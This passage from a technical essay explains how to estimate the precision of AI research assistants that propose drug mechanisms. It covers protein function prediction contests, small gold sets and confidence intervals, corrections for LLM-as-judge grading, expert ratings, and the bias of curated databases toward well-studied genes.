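The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a recurring contest in predicting what proteins do, also relies on later annotations. Contestants predict single functions, such as "binds DNA", which are closer to one link of a mechanism than to a whole chain. Friedberg and Radivojac (2016), two of the organizers, describe the procedure in *Community-Wide Evaluation of Computational Function Prediction*. The organizers release a large set of proteins with no experimentally established function, and contestants submit predictions by a deadline. Over at least the next several months, curators add experimental findings to public databases. The organizers then score the predictions for the proteins that have gained an annotation.

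In the first contest, in 2010–2011, 866 of 50,000 proteins (1.7%) gained an annotation, and in the second, 3,681 of 100,000 did. The organizers set the remaining proteins aside as unknown, which is open-world scoring. But for each protein that gained an annotation, they counted every predicted function that was still missing as false. If a program predicted three functions and curators had confirmed one, its precision for that protein was 1/3. If a laboratory demonstrated the second function a year later, the precision of the same predictions would be 2/3.

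Dessimoz, Škunca and Thomas raised this objection in 2013. Friedberg and Radivojac accept that a correct prediction can count as an error, but reply that this has not substantially affected CAFA. They argue that their measures are robust and that newly added functions may be unusually hard to predict.

The fourth contest gives this reply some support. In *On the state of protein function prediction*, Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026) scored 148 methods after annotations had accumulated for five years and found that rankings in the traditional categories were stable over time. The precision figures could still be wrong, because unrecorded functions can lower every method's precision without changing the rankings.

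For the third CAFA contest, the organizers ran experimental screens across whole genomes, described in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019). A screen tests nearly every gene for the same function, so a gene that shows no effect provides a negative result under the conditions of that screen. *Benchmarking gene ontology function predictions using negative annotations* (2020) proposes also scoring predictions against recorded negatives.

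More recently, *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a server that stores prediction programs in fixed form and rescores them with each database release, about every eight weeks. The paper, whose authors include Friedberg and Radivojac, acknowledges that CAFA may have misjudged some methods because curators had not yet validated their correct predictions. Repeated scoring will correct some of these errors. But new releases mostly add confirmations, and both false predictions and true ones that nobody tests stay absent from the database however long the organizers wait.

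Some of CAFA's answers may also have been published before contestants made their predictions, because curators may enter published findings after the deadline. Gillis and Pavlidis (2013) found that many of the most informative predictions in the first contest were "post-dictions", already documented in the literature.

The organizers of the fifth contest therefore also examined performance on a strict set of unpublished annotations. Their report, *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026), finds that accuracy improved over all methods from earlier rounds. It attributes the improvement to language models trained on protein sequences, accurately predicted 3D structures and more experimental annotations. A sixth contest opened in October 2025.

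Programs do much worse on proteins whose functions are already partly known. On LAFA's data from September 2025 to March 2026, the leading program, PROTEA, scored 0.48 out of 1 on a variant of F1 for proteins with no earlier experimental annotations, and 0.22 for proteins that already had some annotations of the same kind and gained more. The proteins in the second group had database entries at the start, but those entries lacked the newly confirmed functions. Closed-world scoring at that time would have marked correct predictions of those functions as false. Some of the predictions that LAFA now counts as errors may also turn out to be correct.

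### How TruthHypo labels a hypothesis false

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar time split to language models. Its benchmark, TruthHypo, contains 2,024 questions about pairs such as a chemical and a gene. The model must say whether one raises or lowers the other, or whether they have no relation. The answers come from PubTator 3.0, a network of relationships that software extracts from biomedical papers. For the 1,350 related pairs, the researchers used relationships that more than one paper reported and that first appeared in 2024 or later, after the models' training data ended.

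The other 674 pairs have the label "no relation" because the network contained no direct link between the chemical and the gene. Most of these labels are probably right, since most chemicals have no direct effect on most genes. But any single label could be wrong, because nobody may have studied the pair or the software may have missed the relevant sentence.

Another of Xiong and colleagues' experiments shows how much such a network can miss. They split the models' reasoning into separate claims and had a language model judge whether a source supported each one. For GPT-4o-mini's unaided reasoning about chemicals and genes, the judge found support in the network for 45% of the claims. This rose to 74% when the judge could also use papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

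The effect on the benchmark's scores is limited. With access to both the network and the papers, GPT-4o answered 67% of the questions correctly. The published scores imply that it made about 669 errors:

| Type of error | Number | What the label rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong effect for a related pair | 336 | A recorded relationship |
| "No relation" for a related pair | 147 | A recorded relationship |
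| A relationship for a "no relation" pair | 186 | No record of a relationship |

Only the last group depends on closed-world scoring. If all 186 of those answers were correct, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise to 76%. Relationships missing from the database could also lower it, because some of the 488 "no relation" answers counted as correct might be wrong.

TruthHypo's precision figures would be misleading for a real search even if every label were right, because Xiong and colleagues set the share of unrelated pairs at a third of the questions. A program that always proposed a relationship would have a precision of 67%, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model they tested, did no better without outside information. GPT-4o's precision was 87%. If it searched 10,000 pairs of which only 100 were related, and made errors at the same rates, it would find 89 of the related pairs and propose about 2,730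 false ones, for a precision of 3%.

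## How much can forty known answers tell us about a thousand proposals?

In the example of 1,000 proposals, the assistant matched 30 of the 40 gold answers, a precision of 75% on the gold set. A different 40 drug-disease pairs would probably have given a slightly different figure. Even if the 40 are a random sample, this result is compatible with a precision anywhere from about 60% to 86% among all 1,000.

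An evaluator can try to narrow this range by having a language model grade the other 960 proposals or by asking experts about them. The model's grades help only if they closely match the truth, and expert opinion measures something different from truth.

### The error bar on 30 out of 40

If we drew many samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The textbook formula for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which gives 62% to 88% for 30 out of 40.

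*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions because it usually makes the interval too narrow. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also breaks down at extreme scores. If the assistant had matched all 40 answers, the interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that no uncertainty remained.

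They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96.$$

This gives 60% to 86% for 30 out of 40, and 91% to 100% for 40 out of 40. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every precision as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 30 out of 40, the two intervals match to the nearest percentage point.

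If the sample is random, the list of 1,000 therefore contains between 600 and 860 true mechanisms. As a percentage of the list, this range would be only slightly wider for a million proposals, because its width depends mainly on the number of gold answers.

### Telling 75% from 80%

To get the margin down to 5 points on either side of 75%, an evaluator needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 288$$

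gold answers. At 4% coverage, the assistant would have to make about 7,200 proposals to produce that many. Even 288 is a bare minimum. An assistant with a true precision of 80% would score below 80% in about half of all samples of that size, and the evaluator then couldn't rule out 75%. Having an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes more:

| Comparison | Gold answers needed |
|---|---|
| One assistant at 80% against a fixed standard of 75% | About 560 |
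| Two assistants at 75% and 80%, on separate gold sets | About 1,100 each |
| The same two assistants on one gold set, if exactly one of them is right on 15% of the pairs | About 470 |

Using the same gold set for both assistants helps because the pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise to the comparison. Forty answers are still enough for coarser conclusions, such as ruling out a precision of 50%.

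### When the gold answers come in families

These figures assume that each gold answer is independent evidence. But DrugMechDB has about three indications per drug, and many drugs belong to families that work the same way. An assistant that correctly explains how one statin lowers cholesterol will probably be right about the others, so five statins provide little more evidence than one.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. If the 40 pairs came from ten drug families of four, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5 and the 40 answers would be as informative as 16 independent ones. The Wilson interval would then run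 from about 51% to 90%.

Qiu (2026) measured how much precision language model tests lose when their problems share sources, in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. When 100 math problems each came from a different template, the score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The loss was smaller for programming tasks, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

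A gold set with only a few drug families can't give a reliable estimate of its own ρ. Qiu estimated the correlation from other systems' earlier results on the same programming tasks, and an evaluator could do the same with earlier assistants' results on DrugMechDB.

### Letting a language model grade the rest

An *automated judge* is a language model that grades proposals in place of an expert or an experiment. It can grade all 960 uncovered proposals quickly, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use such grades without assuming they are correct. The judge also grades the gold set, where the evaluator can measure its errors against the known answers. The evaluator then subtracts the judge's average error on the gold set from its average grade on the other proposals.

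Suppose the judge accepts 768 of the 960 uncovered proposals, or 80%. On the gold set, it does the following:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal matches the gold answer | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Proposal does not match | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The judge wrongly accepted 8 proposals and wrongly rejected 2, so it overestimated the share of correct proposals by (8 − 2)/40, or 15 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected precision of 65% for the uncovered proposals.

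The uncertainty has two parts. One is the sampling error in the judge's average error, measured on 40 cases, and the other is the sampling error in its average grade, measured on 960:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2275}{40} + \frac{0.16}{960}} \approx 0.15.$$

Here 0.2275 is the variance of the judge's error, counted as +1 for a wrong acceptance, −1 for a wrong rejection and 0 otherwise, and 0.16 is the variance of its grades. The estimate is therefore 65%, give or take 15 points. The textbook formula for the gold set alone gave 75%, give or take 13 points, so adding grades for 960 more proposals made the estimate less certain.

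The interval is wide because this judge provides little information, not because the method is faulty. *Revisiting inference after prediction*, an independent check from 2023, found that prediction-powered inference produced intervals with the stated reliability, while an earlier method of using predictions did so only under very strong assumptions.

### Why a weak judge removes no uncertainty

In the example, the 960 grades contribute only about 3% of the variance. The rest comes from the judge's average error, measured on just 40 cases. That error varies more from case to case (variance 0.2275) than the correctness of the proposals does (0.1875), so its average is harder to estimate than the precision itself.

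A judge that accepts everything is wrong about the 10 mismatches, so the correction is 25 points and the corrected estimate is 100% − 25% = 75%. This is the same as the score on the gold set, with the same uncertainty. The judge in the example is nearly as uninformative. It accepts 93% of the correct proposals and 80% of the incorrect ones, so its few rejections mostly add noise.

A judge that made only two errors on the gold set, one in each direction, would have reduced the margin to about 7 points, a little over half the margin from the gold set alone.

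Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a tuned version that protects against weak judges. It starts from the gold score and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the uncovered proposals and on the gold set:

$$0.75 + \lambda(0.80 - 0.90).$$

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best value of λ for yes-or-no grades. It is the covariance between the judge's grades and the truth, divided by the variance of the grades, and multiplied by the share of proposals without gold answers:

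$$\lambda = \frac{0.025}{0.09} \times 0.96 \approx 0.27.$$

The tuned estimate is 72%, with a margin of 13.2 points, compared with 13.4 for the gold set alone. Tuning keeps the judge from doing much harm to the estimate but can't make it useful.

With very many uncovered proposals, the tuned interval is √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the interval from the gold set alone, where *r* is the correlation between the grades and the truth. Halving the interval would require a correlation of about 0.87, but the correlation in the example is only 0.19.

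Real judges can be just as weak. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares automated judges with workers' own labels and reports an *r*² of at most 0.085. Tuning could therefore reduce the standard deviation by at most 4.3%, and in practice adding the judges did not consistently improve on the human labels alone.

### Which correction should an evaluator use?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct proposals it accepts (28/30, or 93%), and its *specificity*, the share of incorrect proposals it rejects (2/10, or 20%):

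$$\frac{\text{acceptance rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.80 + 0.20 - 1}{0.93 + 0.20 - 1} = 0.$$

Taken literally, this estimate means that none of the 960 proposals without known answers is true, because the judge accepted 80% of them and it also accepts 80% of incorrect proposals. But its specificity was measured on only ten incorrect proposals. If it had rejected three of those instead of two, the estimate would have been that 43% of the 960 are true.

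The denominator is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose grades are unrelated to the truth. Here it is 0.13, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by 7.5.

Lee and colleagues show that this correction remains unbiased in large samples even when the gold set has a different share of true proposals from the rest of the list, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference does not have this advantage.

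Lee and colleagues also worked out when their corrected judge is better than using the human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true precision is 75%, both must be at least about 88%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

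Chen and colleagues compared the corrections and prefer the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, or methods equivalent to it. One of their experiments resembles the drug example in size. They took 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, and used a random tenth of the votes to correct two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The average widths of the 90% intervals were:

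| Method | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 27–30 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 35–44 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 76–96 |

The textbook formula gives an interval about 25 points wide from the human votes alone, so these judges' grades apparently added no precision, even with the best correction. Leaving the grades uncorrected was worse, because for some combinations of judge and models the intervals never contained the true value.

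Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises evaluators to measure *J* before relying on any correction, and to report it with its own interval. His case study on biology exam questions shows how inaccurate corrections can be when *J* is low. The judge's *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan and Gladen's correction, using one shared set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

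When *J* is this low, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim, and warns against choosing whichever method gives the most favorable estimate. The judge in the drug example has a *J* of 0.13, so the evaluator should report 30 out of 40 with its Wilson interval and leave the judge out.

Better judges can be worth using. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested two corrections, including prediction-powered inference, on four collections of short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference results than a small number of expert labels did. The correction that did better on average was less consistent across collections.

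### Can expert opinion stand in for gold answers?

When few correct answers are known, an evaluator could ask pharmacologists which of the other proposals seem right, and treat their opinions as the answers. A large survey by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gives an idea of what a score based on those opinions would measure.

Researchers invited scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each scientist received five of these to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue the idea. In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After the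 researchers removed careless responses, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained.

The scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as more probable and more feasible but less novel, and were more willing to pursue them. This preference may be partly justified, since scientists often have evidence for their own hypotheses, and a similar idea may be true for the same reasons. But familiarity alone could also produce this pattern. The survey can't separate the two explanations because it checked the ideas against opinions, not experimental results. Either way, an assistant could improve its score by proposing what the experts already believe.

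Scientists' willingness to pursue an idea is an even poorer substitute for a known correct answer. It depended most on how probable they thought the idea was, but scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue AI-generated ideas even though they rated them no less probable, feasible or novel. The ideas were also skewed, because the models rarely proposed that an expected effect was absent. Authors proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, and in 90.6% of those cases no model did.

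Experts also disagree. Bao and colleagues examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If one paper in each pair is better and all reviewers are equally accurate, each reviewer picks it at most about 73% of the time. Judging papers is a different task from judging mechanisms, so these figures are only a rough guide.

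Errors in the experts' answers bias the score. Suppose an expert classifies 80% of true proposals and 80% of false ones correctly. An assistant with a true precision of 75% would appear to have 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65%. More opinions of the same quality would only narrow the interval around 65%. Prediction-powered inference wouldn't help either, because it would correct the automated judge toward the experts' opinions instead of the truth.

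Automated judges were also poor substitutes for the experts. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions as the scientists, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. The models rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. Even if the scientists' ratings were all correct, a correlation of 0.35 would narrow an interval by only about 6%. Stronger models have since replaced these three, so current judges may do better.

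The researchers also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. In 67% of biology comparisons, it correctly predicted which of two ideas a scientist would consider more probable. This makes it a better predictor of expert opinion, but it still hasn't been trained on whether the ideas are true.

The scientists knew the ideas came from AI, which may have affected their ratings. The survey also used general-purpose models that answered once, so its results may not apply to research assistants that search the literature and revise their ideas.

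Expert opinion may be more useful as the judge. Prediction-powered inference works with grades from any source, so experts could rate both the gold set and the uncovered proposals, and we could check their ratings against the gold answers to see how far to trust them. The scientists in the survey took about 15 minutes to rate five ideas. At that pace, rating the 960 uncovered proposals would take about 48 hours of expert time, and rating a random sample would take less.

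### The assumption behind every interval

All these methods assume that the gold set resembles the rest of the list. The Wilson interval treats the 40 pairs as a random sample. Prediction-powered inference requires the judge's average error to be the same on covered and uncovered proposals, and Rogan and Gladen's correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on both. These assumptions may fail because curators do not pick drugs at random and a judge may grade famous mechanisms from memory.

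Comparing the judge's acceptance rates provides a rough check. In the example, the judge accepted 90% of the covered proposals and 80% of the uncovered ones. With only 40 covered proposals, this gap could easily be due to chance, but it would also appear if the uncovered proposals were worse.

The intervals do not account for this kind of error. If the judge overestimated precision on the uncovered proposals by 40 points, instead of the 15 points measured on the gold set, the true precision of those proposals would be 40%. That is below the interval of 50% to 80%, and more gold answers of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

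## Which mechanisms get into curated databases, and how does that distort the score?

A mechanism becomes a gold answer only if researchers choose to study it, an experiment detects it, somebody writes it up and a curator enters it in a database. Each step favors genes, proteins and diseases that are already well known:

| Step | What has the advantage | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers choose what to study | Genes with earlier papers and easily available materials | Study bias |
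| An experiment detects an effect | Effects that common methods can pick up, in proteins that laboratories test often | Detection bias |
| Researchers write up the results | Positive results and familiar genes | Publication bias |
| A curator enters the finding | Findings in the sources that curators read | Curation bias |

These advantages multiply. If well-studied mechanisms were 2.5 times as likely as others to get through each step, they would be about 39 times (2.5⁴) as likely to get through all four.

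### From the laboratory to the database

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) predicted the number of papers on each human gene from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological features. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual counts, and predictions from just 15 of the features were almost as good. These 15 include the gene's length and the amount of its protein that cells make, which probably affected how easily researchers could study the gene with older methods.

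Genes that were studied early also continue to receive more attention. The 16% of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Some of this attention is deserved, because the most-studied genes were three to five times more likely to be sensitive to damaging mutations or to turn up in genetic studies of human traits. However, they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes. The gap between these ratios only suggests bias, since attention need not be proportional to importance. Stoeger and colleagues also found that the same features predicted both when researchers first described a gene and whether a disease gene had a drug, so study bias probably affects databases of drug mechanisms too.

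Detection bias is easiest to see in databases of which proteins bind to each other. In a common type of experiment, researchers use one protein as bait and record what sticks to it. Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues simulated such experiments for a cell in which no proteins interact (*Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, 2024). They used each protein as bait as often as real laboratories had, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,700. The simulated database contained "hubs", a few proteins with very many partners, and the numbers of partners followed the same type of distribution as in real databases. Real hubs may exist, but a long list of recorded partners is weak evidence that a protein is one.

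Systematic testing can remove much of this bias. *Peroxisomal interactome mapping enables network-based modelling of function and disease* reports that disease-associated proteins have an average of 29.7 known partners in a large general network, compared with 12.8 for other proteins. In a systematic screen of proteins connected with peroxisomes, which are small cell compartments, the averages were 8.9 and 7.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

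Large experiments also affect which kinds of facts get recorded. In *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function* (2013), Schnoes, Ream and colleagues traced the experimental annotations in a major protein database to their sources. They found that 108 of 76,137 articles, or 0.14%, supplied the annotations for 25% of the proteins. Of the terms these large studies assigned, 57% described where in the cell a protein is found and 5% described its molecular function, such as which reaction it speeds up. In smaller studies, 22% to 26% of terms described molecular function, which is the kind of fact needed to describe a mechanism.

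*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers who screen nearly every gene return to familiar ones when they write up the results. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a change, and the studies' titles and abstracts mentioned 161 of them. No abstract has room for thousands of genes, so a small number is expected. The 18,295 genes had received about as much research attention as human genes in general, but the 161 had received much more. Genes affected by a known compound had about four times the odds of being mentioned, which probably gives them a further advantage in databases of drug mechanisms.

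*Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) measured the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and close to 1 if a single gene has nearly all of them. For human genes in the Gene Ontology, the coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. For links between drugs and genes in DrugBank, one of DrugMechDB's main sources, it was 0.70.

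Haynes and colleagues also compared the number of papers linking a gene to a disease with the evidence for the link in gene-activity data from more than 41,000 patients. They found almost no correlation (−0.003). This suggests that the number of papers is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. It doesn't show that the papers are wrong, because a gene can contribute to a disease without being more or less active in patients.

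Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, found Gini coefficients between 0.4 and 0.65 for human proteins throughout 2013–2022. This is partly because newly annotated proteins often enter the database with only the vague label "protein binding". Among proteins that had an experimental annotation by 2013, the coefficient for knowledge of molecular function fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

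DrugMechDB draws half of the pairs from less common diseases, which should reduce the bias toward common ones, but it accepts only secondary sources, which favors mechanisms that somebody has already summarized.

### How to score well by naming famous genes

Famous genes and proteins appear in so many gold answers that a program can match some of the answers just by naming them. A *popularity baseline*, which ranks candidates only by how often they already appear in the database or the literature, measures how well this works. If an assistant scores no higher than the baseline, its score is no evidence that it knows anything about the particular drug and disease.

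Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, built such a baseline for networks of biomedical facts. An item's *degree* is its number of recorded links. The researchers repeatedly swapped the ends of links at random, which keeps every item's degree but scrambles what it is linked to. The share of scrambled networks that contain a given link is the link's probability based on popularity alone. For items with *u* and *v* links in a network of *m* links, this is approximately

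$$P = \frac{uv}{\sqrt{(uv)^2 + (m-u-v+1)^2}}.$$

In a network of 10,000 links, a protein with 200 links and a disease with 100 would have a 90% probability of being linked. For a protein and a disease with 5 links each, the probability would be 0.25%. The formula uses no information about what the protein does.

To test the baseline, Zietz and colleagues hid 30% of the links in each of 20 networks. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random true link above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The baseline scored above 0.9 in 14 of the networks. But when they calculated popularity from a protein network based partly on the literature and used it to predict the results of systematic screens, which test proteins evenly, the score was about 0.5.

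Specialized prediction programs can depend heavily on this shortcut. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) examined programs that predict which proteins a drug acts on. A baseline that used only the protein performed about as well as state-of-the-art programs. When the researchers balanced the test so that each drug and protein appeared about equally often in true and false pairs, the baseline's performance fell almost to chance, and MIDTI, an advanced deep-learning program, also did much worse.

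In *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*, Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026) retrained several programs on networks whose drug-disease links they had scrambled while preserving each item's number of links, or degree. They found no evidence that degree alone explained the programs' predictions. But the programs performed substantially worse on an independent set of treatments for rare diseases, so beating a popularity baseline doesn't guarantee that a program will do well on neglected cases.

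The design of the program may explain some of these differences. In *KG-bench*, a test of programs that look for new uses of old drugs, the items in true drug-disease links had an average degree of 58.2, compared with 14.7 in false ones. Without descriptions of the drugs or diseases, one type of neural network reached an AUROC of 0.82, while other types did no better than chance.

*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (Siu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave six open language models the same test. It asked them which proteins would be the target of a first clinical trial for a given disease in a given year. For each correct protein, the list of candidates included ten others that researchers had already targeted in trials for related diseases. A baseline that counted the related diseases for which each protein had been in trials scored 0.754. The models, without access to outside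 evidence, scored between 0.72 and 0.77.

The models may not have reached their answers by counting trials, but these scores give little reason to use the models instead of a trial count. The models tested had at most 70 billion parameters and answered yes or no without reasoning first, so stronger assistants may do better.

Other evidence that language models favor familiar answers is mixed. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was more famous than the right one. Accuracy correlated negatively with the popularity of the chosen option, averaging between −0.76 and −0.95 for each model family. But because the wrong options were always more famous, even random guessing would produce a negative correlation.

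In *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, GPT-4 had to identify the gene responsible for a patient's rare disease. It listed FOXG1 among its top ten candidates in 22% of the experiments, although FOXG1 was never the correct answer.

### What happens to the 75%

Suppose we divide the 1,000 proposals in the running example according to how well studied the genes in them are:

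| | Gold answers | Matches | Score | Proposals in the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied genes | 36 | 29 | 81% | 200 |
| Little-studied genes | 4 | 1 | 25% | 800 |
| All | 40 | 30 | 75% | 1,000 |

Well-studied genes make up 90% of the gold set but only 20% of the list. Weighting each score by its group's share of the list gives

$$0.2 \times 0.81 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \approx 0.36.$$

The estimated precision has fallen from 75% to 36%, although the gold answers and matches have not changed. The new estimate is also much less certain. The Wilson interval for 1 match out of 4 runs from about 5% to 70%. Even if we treat the 81% as exact, precision over the full list could be from about 20% to 72%. One more match among the four would raise the estimate to 56%, and one fewer would lower it to 16%.

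Models may well score lower on little-studied genes. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, tested 27 language models on questions about human genes. They counted a gene as neglected if its name began with "LOC", a provisional label for genes that have no standard name yet. The models were substantially less accurate on these genes than on the others. This may be partly because established names often contain clues to what a gene does, while a provisional label is little more than a number.

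### Why well-studied cases are still valuable

The evaluator shouldn't discard the 36 well-studied cases, because their answers are the most trustworthy. Several independent groups worked out imatinib's mechanism over decades and tested important links by intervening on them. The recorded answer for an obscure protein may come from a single large screen.

The quality of the evidence can vary greatly, even for one protein. Phan, Joshi and colleagues measured the information in annotations in bits, giving more bits to rarer and more specific ones. For huntingtin, the protein mutated in Huntington's disease, about 900 annotations from large-scale experiments contributed only 5 bits, while small-scale studies contributed more than 330.

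Wrong gold answers lower the score of a correct assistant, so errors in the database could explain part of the gap between 81% and 25%.

*Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* points out that some popular proteins, such as p53 and AKT, really are central to the signals that control cell survival, so an assistant that often names them may often be right. The review recommends checking whether a program's predictions get worse when the connections in its network are shuffled so that each node keeps its number of connections. If they don't, the program was probably relying on popularity.

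The well-studied cases are also useful for some practical questions. An assistant that can't explain well-understood drugs is unlikely to explain obscure ones well. For a laboratory that works only on well-studied targets, 81% is more relevant than 36%.

### Reporting the groups separately

The simplest remedy is to report 29 out of 36 and 1 out of 4 alongside the total, which can hide differences between groups. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) reports that one program, RotatE, was more accurate than another, RNNLogic, in most popularity groups but less accurate overall.

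It also helps to report a popularity baseline for each group. The program *NovelHTI* predicts which proteins medicinal herbs act on. For proteins with fewer than ten known partners, it found more than 75% of the true targets, while a baseline that ranked proteins by their number of known partners found about 5%. That gap is much better evidence than a high overall score, which could come mostly from the hubs.

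Separate scores require no assumption about the uncovered proposals, so they don't give a precision for the full list. The fewer gold answers a group has, the less informative its score is. The evaluator also has to choose the groups before seeing the scores, because otherwise it is easy to find a division that makes the assistant look good or bad.

### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

An evaluator can weight gold answers based on their chance of being in the database, estimated from each group's coverage. In the example, the database covers 36 of 200 proposals about well-studied genes (18%) and 4 of 800 about little-studied ones (0.5%), so each gold answer counts as 5.6 proposals in the first group and 200 in the second. The estimated number of true mechanisms is 29 × 5.6 + 1 × 200 ≈ 361, or 36% of the 1,000 proposals, as before. With such unequal weights, the 40 answers provide about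 as much information as 6 equally weighted ones.

This method assumes that the covered proposals in each group resemble the uncovered ones, which is doubtful. The four little-studied genes in the database are probably among the better-known members of their group, so even 25% may be too high for the rest.

Neglected genes also differ biologically from others. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* finds that they tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, similarly conclude that poorly studied cancer genes "are not missing at random". An evaluator can use more detailed groups to account for differences they know about and can measure, but each group then contains fewer gold answers.

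Every proposal must also have some chance of being covered. Li (2026) explains in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that when a fixed rule excludes certain cases, no weighting of the remaining cases can represent them. DrugMechDB has a rule against papers that report experiments, so no weighting of its entries can represent mechanisms that appear only in such papers.

### Allowing for the worst case

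Another option is to assume nothing about the 960 uncovered proposals and keep the limits of 3% and 99% from open-world scoring. These limits hold whatever the selection bias, as long as the 40 gold answers are correct.

We can narrow the limits by adding one assumption at a time. If we assume that 81% of the uncovered proposals about well-studied genes are true, and still assume nothing about the others, the limits become 16% and 96%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 796 uncovered proposals about little-studied genes, so better information about well-studied genes would hardly narrow them further.

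Li applies similar reasoning to comparisons between two programs. If a benchmark omits a share *W* of the cases and one program leads by Δ on the rest, the other program is better overall when that lead shrinks by more than Δ/*W* on the omitted cases. For example, if our assistant leads a rival by 10 points on the gold set, which omits 96% of the proposals, the threshold is 0.10/0.96, or about 10.4 points. The rival is then better overall if it leads by even half a point on the omitted proposals.

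Omissions on this scale are common. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks, most from outside biology, and found that seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units they were supposed to cover.

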